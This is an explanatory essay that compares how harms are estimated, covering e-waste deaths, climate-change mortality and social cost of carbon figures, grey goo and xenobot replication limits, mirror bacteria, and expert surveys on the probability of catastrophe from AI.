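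Data on the harm from electronic waste are hard to get because workers take in several pollutants at once. A worker who burns cables inhales lead, dioxins and fine particles. Researchers could estimate the effect of each pollutant separately, but they would still have to work out how much of the worker's exposure came from e-waste and whether the pollutants do more harm together than separately.

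There are also few cohort studies like those behind the estimates for air pollution. Much of the research, including newer projects such as the one planned in *Ecological Burden of e-Waste in Bangladesh*, takes a single set of measurements instead. This design can reveal high exposure and early signs of damage, but it is badly suited to counting deaths from cancer or heart disease decades later. When a site like Agbogbloshie closes, its workers may move elsewhere, which makes them harder to follow.

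Records are also missing. Informal workers are often self-employed or work casually for relatives, beyond the reach of labour law, and no employer keeps a list of them or reports their injuries.

Someone could attempt a partial estimate for lead alone. The rival estimates for 2019 attribute 0.9 million to 5.5 million deaths to lead from all sources, so lead from e-waste can't have caused more than that. Setting a tighter limit would require knowing what share of the world's lead exposure comes from e-waste, which a study of one town can't show. Extrapolating from Guiyu would be especially risky because researchers chose the town for its severe pollution.

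The existing totals for lead and air pollution in principle already include any deaths that e-waste causes through lead or smoke, so adding a separate e-waste toll would count those deaths twice. If researchers had the data to separate out e-waste's share, they could report it as a source within those totals, as they do for fossil fuels in estimates for outdoor air pollution.

E-waste is known to cause harm, but the total is not yet known, so it can't be ranked by deaths as air pollution can. It would be wrong to count the harm as zero or to use the 62 million tonnes of waste as a substitute. The missing total hardly matters in a comparison with xenobots confined to a dish, but whether e-waste kills thousands of people a year or hundreds of thousands could change how it ranks against a small chance of a catastrophe that kills millions.

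## How damage from climate change is projected

Unlike e-waste, climate change has plenty of damage totals, but they measure different things. Counts of heat deaths cover warming that has already happened. Projections give a central estimate of the deaths or lost income that future emissions will cause. Warnings of collapse concern tail risk, the chance of outcomes far worse than the central estimate. People who rank climate change against risks from advanced machines often quote one of these as if it were another.

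### Deaths from heat so far

The latest global estimates of heat deaths come from the 2026 report of the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of health and climate. According to Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk* (2026), heat killed an estimated average of 540,800 people a year between 2016 and 2023, and 68% of those deaths, about 370,000 a year, were attributed to human-caused warming. The total for 2023 was a record 710,000, with 71.5% attributed to climate change. The other 200,000 or so people would have died of heat that year anyway, so 710,000 overstates the toll of climate change.

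The project's director, Marina Romanello, seems to have confused total heat deaths with those caused by climate change. The Straits Times' *Climate change must be declared ‘global health emergency’*, an AFP report, quotes her as saying that heat killed three million people in eight years and that climate change caused 68% of those deaths. But 540,800 heat deaths a year for eight years is 4.3 million, and 68% of that is about three million. Taking 68% of three million would attribute only two million deaths to climate change.

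The same article describes the heat deaths as "recorded by states". Countries record deaths, but researchers usually have to model how many of them heat caused, as they do for air pollution. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe in summer* (Barnes, Masselot and colleagues, 2026) does this for 854 European cities from June to August 2026. The researchers used weather records and 36 climate models to estimate how much of each city's daily temperature was due to human-caused warming, then subtracted that amount to get a second, cooler summer. They estimated deaths in both summers using the same curves relating temperature to deaths, with a separate curve for each age group, and attributed the difference to climate change.

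A simpler formula, from a study of heatwaves by Hundessa, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Global excess deaths associated with heatwaves in 2023*, shows the arithmetic:

excess deaths = (RR − 1) × heatwave days × usual deaths per day

Here RR is the relative risk of death on heatwave days. Suppose a city usually has 50 deaths a day, heatwaves raise the death rate by 8%, so RR is 1.08, and one summer has ten heatwave days. Heat then causes 0.08 × 10 × 50 = 40 deaths. If only four of those days would have been heatwave days without climate change, heat would have caused 16 deaths. The other 24, or 60%, are attributable to climate change.

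Barnes and colleagues estimate 50,391 heat deaths in the 854 cities (46,026 to 53,878) and attribute 32,619 of them, or 65%, to climate change. The share was lower, 57%, in the severe heatwave of late June, because those days would have been dangerous even in a cooler climate. It was highest in places such as Estonia, where the summer was fairly mild and without warming would barely have been hot enough to kill anyone, so a high share doesn't imply a large number of deaths.

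Many national agencies compare registered deaths with the number expected in a normal season, which provides a partial check. Barnes and colleagues find these official figures broadly consistent with their own, allowing for differences in the places and dates covered. Their curves are based on deaths between 2000 and 2019, so they don't reflect any later change in how well people cope with heat. The curves also don't account for humidity or how early in the summer the heat came, which may make the estimate too low.

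Estimates of heat deaths depend as much on the definition of heat as on the model. Hundessa and colleagues count only deaths from heatwaves in the hottest four months of the year, and define a heatwave as two or more consecutive days hotter than 95% of days at that location. They estimate 178,486 deaths for 2023, a quarter of the Lancet Countdown's 710,000, and attribute 54% of them to climate change. Most of the gap probably comes from days that were hot enough to raise the death rate but were not part of a heatwave.

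They also estimate just 2,881 deaths in Africa, against 66,443 in Europe, which has about half as many people. Africans are much younger on average, which would explain some of this. But the study treats May to August as the hottest months throughout the northern hemisphere, while much of West Africa is hottest in March and April. Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) find in *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change* that attribution studies have focused on rich countries, and mostly on heat and extreme weather. Counts of heat deaths exclude the toll from malaria, hunger or floods that warming has made worse, which is much less certain.

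### Deaths from cold

Counts of heat deaths leave out the deaths from cold that warming prevents. The comment *Are there more cold deaths than heat deaths?* cites a worldwide analysis that attributes about 4.6 million deaths a year to cold and 489,000 to heat. *Understanding and Addressing Temperature Impacts on Mortality*, which uses data from 115 countries and territories, also finds that cold kills more people than heat in most settings, including poorer tropical countries. Hajdu (2025) estimates that recent changes in Europe's temperatures increased deaths in summer but reduced them by more in the other seasons, for a net 869,000 fewer deaths between 2015 and 2024.

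If Hajdu is right, recent warming has saved lives in Europe on balance, even though heat deaths there have risen. This is consistent with the findings of Barnes and colleagues, who studied only the summer, but it does not show that further warming would be safe. In these studies, "cold" means any temperature below the one at which fewest people die, which in many places is fairly warm. A mild autumn day can count as cold, and a few degrees of warming would remove only part of the risk. The net figure shows how warming changes the number of deaths, but heat deaths are still needed to show whom it harms, because fewer winter deaths in Europe do not help a farm worker who collapses in the summer heat in India.

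### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to lives and money

Researchers project future damage by using several models in sequence. They first assume a path for emissions, and a climate model converts it into warming. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, estimates about 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. The researchers then work out local temperatures and apply curves that relate them to deaths, harvests or income. To find the damage from one extra tonne, they run the sequence with and without a small pulse of extra emissions, then divide the difference in damage by the size of the pulse.

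The social cost of carbon is the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, expressed in money. Economists include deaths by using the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death. They also discount future damage, so a loss counts for less the later it comes. Damage of $100 that occurs 80 years from now counts as about $21 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, and about $9 at 3%.

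In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020) estimated the part of this cost that comes from deaths. They used death records from 40 countries to find how temperature affects people of different ages, then extended the results to 24,378 regions covering the whole world. Both heat and cold raise the death rate, but less where people are richer or used to the local climate. Their projection therefore assumes that economic growth and adaptation will protect many people.

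Adaptation costs money too, and nobody has complete records of the spending. The researchers inferred the cost from behaviour, assuming that people protect themselves until a little more protection would cost more than it is worth to them. If people in one town use less air conditioning than equally rich people in a hotter town, the extra cooling is presumably not worth its price to those in the cooler town.

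In one projection with high emissions, the rise in mortality risk, including the costs of adapting, is equivalent to about 3.2% of the world's income in 2100. Places that are cold today benefit, while poor, hot places suffer badly. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes $36.6 of damage through mortality, and the middle half of the results runs from minus $7.8 to $73.0. A negative value means that the extra tonne prevents more harm from deaths than it causes.

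The Climate Impact Lab, which produced the study, gives a value of $17.1 per tonne for moderate emissions, which are probably closer to the world's present course than the high-emissions path. The high-emissions path leads to more than 4°C of warming by 2100, whereas the Lancet Countdown now expects 2.6 to 3.4°C.

A newer projection, reported in the lab's *Climate change could cause 430000 more deaths annually by 2050*, depends on much the same assumptions about adaptation, especially whether people have electricity for cooling. The small gap between its 430,000 deaths and the 370,000 a year that the Lancet Countdown already attributes to warming doesn't mean that little will change by 2050, because the two figures are calculated differently. The lab compares the future with historical temperatures, and its earlier work subtracts the cold deaths that warming prevents. The Lancet Countdown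 counts only heat deaths and compares them with a world without human-caused warming.

In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), Daniel Bressler, then at Columbia University, added deaths from heat and cold to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. He estimated that emitting an extra 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, about the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans, would cause one additional death by 2100. The estimate uses a baseline scenario in which the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, with 83 million additional deaths over the century. His low estimate is below zero, which means extra emissions could prevent deaths overall. He left out deaths from war, hunger, floods and infectious disease.

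Including these deaths raised DICE's social cost of carbon from $37 to $258 per tonne. The increase of $221 is six times the $36.6 found by Carleton and colleagues. The two studies project different numbers of deaths, put different values on them and discount the future differently, so the gap does not measure scientific disagreement about heat.

In a 2023 report, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the damage from emissions in 2020 at $190 per tonne. The estimate covered deaths, crops, energy use and damage to coasts. It averaged the results of three damage models and used a range of possible futures that drew on expert judgement, rather than a single emissions path. The figure is $190 at a discount rate of 2%, $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%, with the same projected climate and number of deaths. The roughly $250 per tonne implied by the Global E-waste Monitor's climate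 costs falls within that range.

| Estimate | Damage included | Emissions assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carleton and colleagues | Deaths from heat and cold, costs of adapting | High | $36.6 per tonne |
| Climate Impact Lab | The same | Moderate | $17.1 per tonne |
| Bressler | Deaths from heat and cold | High (4.1°C by 2100) | 1 death per 4,434 tonnes |
| Bressler | The same deaths plus economic damage in DICE | High (4.1°C by 2100) | $258 per tonne |
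| EPA | Deaths, crops, energy, coasts and other losses | A range | $190 per tonne |

Official values also depend on who is in office. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of US agencies that had set a common social cost of carbon, withdrew its estimates, and told the EPA to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions. These actions changed what American regulators count but added no evidence about the damage from climate change.

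### A projection that one country could change

Other researchers estimate lost income directly instead of adding up losses from deaths, poor harvests and floods. They compare each region's economic growth in hotter and cooler years, then apply the pattern to projected temperatures. The projected loss depends heavily on how long the effect of a hot year lasts. If each year's heat lowers income by 0.5% for that year only, the loss stays at 0.5%, but if each reduction is permanent, the loss reaches 12% after 26 years.

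Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research used this approach in *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Nature published in April 2024. From about 40 years of data on more than 1,600 regions, they concluded that the world's income would be 19% lower by mid-century than it would be without further climate change (likely range 11 to 29%), whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. People could still be richer than today. The researchers put the damage at $38 trillion a year, six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the results in its climate scenarios for banks.

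In August 2025 Nature published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who also co-wrote the study by Carleton and colleagues. They found implausible swings in the economic data for Uzbekistan. Removing that country cut the projected loss for 2050 from 19% to about 6%, and the loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. In a separate critique, Christof Schötz showed that the paper had understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions share much of the same weather and economic shocks, so the data from the paper's 1,600 regions are not fully independent.

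Kotz and his colleagues corrected the Uzbek data and allowed for the links between regions. They also added controls to the statistical model for changes in data sources and for longer-term trends. The new central estimate was 17%, close to the old one, but the range widened to between 6 and 31%. They accepted that the changes were too large for a correction, and Nature retracted the paper in December 2025. They said they would submit a revised version for peer review.

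The original 19% should no longer appear in a ranking, and the revised 17% is not a safe replacement while it depends on choices that reviewers haven't accepted. Without Uzbekistan, the original method still gives a loss of 6% by 2050, so the retraction doesn't show that the damage is zero. It does show that bad data from a few regions can greatly change a result based on more than a thousand. The interval in the original paper didn't include this source of error, because the paper treated the data as correct.

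### How bad the worst case could be

None of these estimates is meant to describe the worst case. The range that Carleton and colleagues report, for example, leaves out the most damaging quarter of their results. It also covers only deaths from temperature, not the crop failures, mass migration and war that people worried about the end of civilisation usually have in mind.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the possibility that climate change could lead to human extinction or societal collapse. They do not estimate the probability of either, but propose a research programme on what warming of 3°C or more could do, especially through famine, extreme weather, conflict and insect-borne disease, and on how one crisis might set off another. They also cite a projection that by 2070 about two billion people could be living in extremely hot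 areas, where the average annual temperature exceeds 29°C. This figure measures exposure to heat and assumes fairly high emissions and population growth.

Researchers who call for more study of catastrophic climate change point to gaps in what is known. The climate may respond to carbon dioxide more strongly than expected, and societies have never faced warming on this scale. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated, and that studies of climate damage already rely too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Both sides may be right, since research can overuse such scenarios and still neglect what a famine or a war would do at 3°C.

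*Planetary Solvency*, a report that the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries wrote with scientists at the University of Exeter and published in January 2025, warns that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090. The report also sorts possible outcomes by severity. Its "catastrophic" level includes warming of 2°C or more by 2050 and more than two billion deaths, and its "extreme" level includes warming of 3°C or more by 2050 and more than four billion deaths.

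Those death tolls define the levels on a risk scale. They do not come from a model like the one Bressler used to project 83 million deaths over the century at twice the warming of the "catastrophic" level. The actuaries include famine, conflict and ecosystem failure, which Bressler left out, but they do not show step by step how these would kill two billion people. The 50% loss of output appears to come from an earlier report by the institute, which assumed a level of warming that would ruin the economy and worked backwards from it. Actuaries test insurers in a similar way, by asking what could bankrupt them, because a firm that prepares only for the average year may not survive a bad one. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it does not measure how likely ruin is.

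The "extreme" level also requires very fast warming. Human activity had warmed the world by about 1.4°C by 2026, according to Barnes and colleagues. To reach 3°C by 2050, the world would have to warm at more than twice the recent pace of just under 0.3°C a decade. Reaching 2°C by then would require no acceleration, so the link between 2°C and two billion deaths matters more, but little evidence supports it.

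In *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), John Halstead, who researches global catastrophic risks, built several models of how warming could directly cause human extinction and struggled to get the risk above about 1 in 100,000. He argues that cheaper clean energy and weaker growth in coal have made extreme warming much less likely than it once seemed. Mammals, including early primates, lived through periods far hotter than anything now expected, and even severe warming would leave large areas where people could live and grow food. He does not claim that the effects of such warming would be mild or that poor countries would cope well.

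Halstead's evidence is much better on direct routes to extinction than on indirect ones. Early primates had no cities, food trade or nuclear weapons, and today's climate is changing faster than in most of the warm periods he refers to. He considers war between great powers an important indirect danger but thinks climate change would contribute little to it, a political judgement that can't be tested with fossil evidence. An estimate as low as 1 in 100,000 is also very sensitive to mistakes. If there were a 1% chance that he had missed something important, and that made the risk 1 in 1,000, this would add another 1 in 100,000 to the estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, which is a hundred times Halstead's figure for direct extinction but covers more outcomes.

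Halstead and Kemp and colleagues are partly discussing different outcomes. Halstead's claim is about extinction, while Kemp and colleagues include disasters that kill a tenth or a quarter of humanity, and most of the actuaries' scenarios would leave billions of survivors. Halstead could therefore be right about extinction even if Kemp and colleagues are right that such a disaster deserves far more study. They still disagree about whether a badly damaged world would recover and about who has to provide the evidence. Halstead asks for a plausible route from warming to extinction, whereas Kemp and colleagues think a poorly understood danger on this scale is reason enough to investigate. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme outcomes could dominate the calculation of expected damage, even at low probabilities.

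Climate change therefore involves both present harm and speculative risk. Researchers already attribute hundreds of thousands of heat deaths a year to it, although deaths from cold complicate the net total. A climate disaster that kills billions remains speculative. Someone who dismisses AI catastrophe as speculative can consistently cite the heat deaths, but not the actuaries' figure of four billion deaths, because that figure also rests on judgement about events that have never happened.

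## How the risk from self-replicating machines is judged

Climate models start from measured temperatures. Researchers can't measure a machine that doesn't exist, but they can work out what it would need to spread. It would need materials and energy, and it would have to survive outside the laboratory. Each machine would also have to make, on average, more than one working copy before it broke down, or the population would not grow. A machine that failed to meet any of these conditions could not spread, however quickly it copied itself. This analysis can estimate the most harm the machine could do, which may be very great, but not the probability that somebody will build it.

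### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a self-replicating nanomachine smaller than a cell, which he called a replicator. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint his arithmetic. He allowed a billion atoms for the machine and assumed that it could put a million of them in place each second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Some bacteria are about as fast. If every copy starts copying itself as soon as it is complete,

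number of machines after time t = 2^(t / copying time)

If the number of machines doubled every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become more than 68 billion after 36 doublings, which would take ten hours. If the machines were made of carbon, 66 doublings would produce a tonne of them in about 18 hours.

Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, and noted that the chemicals would run out long before its copies outweighed the Earth. He was more worried about replicators that could feed on almost anything outside the bottle. He wrote that these artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo scenario.

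In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas made an early attempt to calculate what would limit self-replicating machines. He estimated that the simplest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. He also estimated that all life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23% of it carbon. Starting with one machine, about 109 doublings would turn all this carbon into replicators, which would take three hours at 100 seconds per doubling. Starting with a million machines would save only 20 doublings, or about half an hour.

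Rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy, so Freitas reasoned that the machines would have to consume living things, which supply both. But living things contain little sulphur, and the designs he looked at were about 4 to 8% sulphur by weight. Collecting enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a different design might need less.

Distance would also delay the machines' spread. If they drifted on the wind from a single place at 10 metres a second, they would take about a month to cover the planet. Someone who released them at a million evenly spaced places could cut that to 40 minutes, so distance protects much better against an accident than against an attack.

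Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery would give off 100 megajoules of heat, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. Processing all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of life would therefore release 5 × 10²³ joules. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, but with about 4°C of warming, the Earth could shed only about 10¹⁶ extra joules a second. Shedding all the heat at that rate would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Machines that worked much faster would heat the planet enough for people to notice.

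Freitas gives 20 months as the time for the whole process. In his own model, however, this is the time for the last doubling alone, and the doublings slowed by heat before it would take about as long again. An error of a factor of two hardly matters here, because the answer depends far more on how much heat the machines waste. Drexler thought that nearly perfect machinery might waste as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas's figures, converted from seconds, show what that would do to the time for the last doubling:

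| Heat wasted per kilogram built | With about 4°C of warming | With the Earth at the boiling point of water |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 20 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas considered the top row the most realistic, since nobody had a design for the more efficient machinery in the other rows. Natural ecosystems, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for every kilogram of carbon they capture. That is a good reason to expect early machines to waste a lot of heat, but it doesn't rule out more efficient ones later.

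He also described a replicator that would leave far less time than 20 months. This "aerovore" would use sunlight to build copies of itself from the gases in air, taking about 46 minutes per copy. Within two days the machines could block out the sun. Someone monitoring sunlight would notice a 1% dimming only about three and a half hours before the sky went dark, although sensitive dust detectors might give more warning. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that anyone could make a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, because most sizeable designs also needed other elements. He agreed that such a replicator could live on air if someone managed to make one.

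Freitas proposed clearing aerovores from the sky with a fleet of tiny machines carrying fine nets, which would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. He expected the fleet to catch up because the aerovores would multiply more slowly once they shaded one another. He also called for infrared satellites to watch for suspicious heat, and for an immediate moratorium on building non-biological replicators that could forage for themselves. Freitas and Merkle later wrote that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that a defensive shield would itself be dangerous. Freitas's calculations show that some versions of grey goo would be slow, but his reassurance about the fast ones depends on people being watchful and on defensive machines that, like the aerovores, don't exist.

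### Whether anyone could or would build it

Some scientists saw no need to calculate the risk. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants in a workshop held with the Royal Academy of Engineering thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The two academies' full report, published in July 2004, concluded more cautiously that there was no evidence anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future. It gave more attention to whether nanoparticles already in production could harm people's health.

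The more cautious judgement is easier to defend. Bacteria copy themselves and are not much bigger than Drexler's imagined machines, so self-copying systems of about that size are clearly physically possible. It is much less clear that anyone could build a tougher one from diamond-like parts.

Drexler himself came to argue that nobody would need to build self-replicating machines. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper on molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of tiny machines to build products molecule by molecule. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the press notice for the paper, runaway replicators are physically possible but not needed for large-scale manufacturing. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that systems that don't replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient. A factory could make the parts for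 a second factory without containing any machine that gathers its own fuel and materials from the environment, just as a machine shop can make tools for another.

This removes the commercial reason for building grey goo. It also makes an accident much less likely, because designing a machine to forage would take a lot of extra work. Freitas also thought that replicators able to consume the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise by accident. Neither argument rules out someone building grey goo as a weapon. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from serious issues, including strategic competition over the technology.

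### How xenobots copy themselves

Xenobots, by contrast, already exist. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) made them from the stem cells of frog embryos. In salt water, about 3,000 of these cells stick together in a ball and within days grow cilia, tiny beating hairs that let the ball swim.

The researchers put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls over five days. The researchers then moved the offspring to another dish with fresh loose cells. In dishes without parents, the loose cells formed no offspring, so the parents' movement was essential.

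In four of the five trials the balls produced one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. Each generation had fewer and smaller members than the one before, until the offspring were too small to swim.

To get more generations, the team used an evolutionary algorithm. It began with 16 random shapes, simulated a group of nine xenobots of each shape, and scored each shape by how many generations its group produced. It then discarded the worst shapes, copied the best with small random changes, and repeated the process. The best design the team could make was a C, whose opening collects loose cells. In three trials, C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations. A fungal infection cut the first trial short. The average rose from 1.2 generations to 3, but there were only eight trials in all.

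The C-shaped parents still had ball-shaped offspring, so the improved design wasn't inherited. Their first offspring were larger, though, and trials with larger first offspring tended to last for more generations. In its news release, the University of Vermont describes xenobots building copies of themselves "again and again", but it also quotes Sam Kriegman, the study's lead author, as saying that the original system "normally dies out" after the parents have had children.

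Replication also stops whenever the researchers stop supplying loose cells. Each dish needs the cells from about 20 embryos, and someone has to cut out the tissue and separate it in a special solution. Ponds contain frog eggs, but not layers of loose frog stem cells. Xenobots live only on energy stored in the egg and fall apart after 10 to 14 days. Kriegman and colleagues also had to keep the dishes at temperatures that suit frog embryos and change the liquid regularly to reduce contamination. These limits are much firmer than the heat limit on grey goo, because the team observed them in real xenobots, while the heat limit depends on a guess about how efficient a future machine would be.

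### When the limits no longer apply

Bongard's lack of worry is therefore reasonable for xenobots in a dish, which cannot spread unless people supply them with cells.

In 2020, the xenobots' makers and an ethicist had already written about what might happen if someone misused the technology. They accepted that malicious efforts might be very hard to detect and might fall outside rules written for scientists. But they judged the risk far lower than that from natural or engineered viruses and bacteria, or from gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows), all of which can already reproduce in the wild. This comparison is more useful than Bongard's because it ranks xenobots against other things that might spread and gives a reason for placing them lower.

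They also wrote that future versions would probably have a metabolism that let them live longer, so researchers would need a reliable way to kill them. They added that versions able to reproduce might enter food chains and ecosystems that were not prepared for them. They had considered the xenobots of 2020 safe partly because those could not reproduce, but a year later the team reported that some xenobots could.

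Experiments since then have not removed the main limits, but researchers are interested in doing so. Kriegman and colleagues suggest that automated design might one day extend the number of generations, control how fast replicators spread, and allow them to use simpler materials than whole cells. The last change would matter most for safety, since a shortage of suitable cells now keeps xenobots from replicating outside a dish. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes moving biobots made from adult human windpipe cells, so frog embryos are not the only possible source. These biobots assemble themselves but have not been shown to replicate.

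A xenobot that could find food in a pond and pass on its design would be closer to a new microbe than to the clusters in the 2021 paper. It would need a new risk assessment, and the result might be alarming, as it was for mirror-image bacteria.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that making one could be extraordinarily dangerous. One of them was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell.

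The scientists asked much the same questions about mirror bacteria that Freitas had asked about grey goo. A mirror bacterium couldn't digest many ordinary nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and a photosynthetic one could live on light, carbon dioxide and minerals. It could also do well outside the laboratory, because the viruses that infect bacteria probably couldn't infect it and many predators might not be able to digest it. Much of the immune system of people, animals and plants recognises germs by the shape of their molecules, so it might not detect a mirror bacterium. The scientists concluded that such a bacterium might cause lethal infections across many species, and recommended that nobody try to create one unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They thought the necessary technology was at least a decade away.

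It is still uncertain how well mirror bacteria would compete with ordinary ones, which can eat a wider range of food. But ordinary bacteria already show that a cell can live and multiply in soil or seawater, so the warning about mirror bacteria doesn't rely on an untested kind of machine, as grey goo does. Neither xenobots nor mirror bacteria had ever escaped, and the two judgements differ because of what each would find to live on. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI rely heavily on expert judgement because no comparable list of physical needs limits the harm it could do.

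## How probabilities are put on catastrophe from AI

Most estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probabilities from specialists when data are lacking. Researchers either ask for the probability of the whole event or divide it into steps, put a probability on each step and combine them.

In a 2020 review, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compared the methods used to quantify existential hazards. They judged each method on its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, whether a small team can use it, and how useful its results are for policy. No method was best overall. The reviewers also complained that people who work on existential risk keep citing poorly made estimates when they could produce better ones.

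### Surveys of researchers

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of those who replied were eligible. The team asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

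The previous round, from 2023, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median then doubled to 10%, but the mean barely changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion near the middle of the group can move the median from 5% to 10%. Journalists sometimes confuse the two measures. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, though it was less than a third of the actual mean.

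In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that in the latest survey round a quarter of researchers put the probability of catastrophe from AI at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The low response rate could also distort the result. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, they would make up about 34% of everyone invited, and the median estimate for everyone invited would be below 10%.

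Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among those who declined to answer the 2023 survey. He made that decision after reading the questions, because many of them took what he called the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

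In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners can't have produced the headline result by replying in large numbers. But the match between this group and everyone else is also a reason to doubt how much expertise the 5% reflects.

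### How wording and the choice of expert move the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts gave different versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen groups. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%. The median was 5% for the general question, which covers loss of control and every other cause. The narrower risk can't be greater than the broader one that includes it, but naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

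The format of the answer can greatly change the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was about 2%. When others saw the odds of some rare events and then answered as "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, but many of them have little practice at distinguishing a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance.

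Estimates of dates give the clearest signs that the order of questions matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. The researchers had first asked the group estimating the date for occupations about four particular jobs, and they suggest that thinking through examples may have changed the answers, though the definitions also differed slightly. In the latest round the gap was still 56 years. In 2023, asking for a probability instead of a year also changed the expected wait for machines that can do every task from 17 years to 34.

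Individuals' public estimates often differ in what they predict and by when. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which would end years sooner. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could give a much lower figure and still agree with Williams about the danger of unregulated AI.

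"Catastrophe" can also mean something much less severe than extinction. Experts in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the word for outcomes such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

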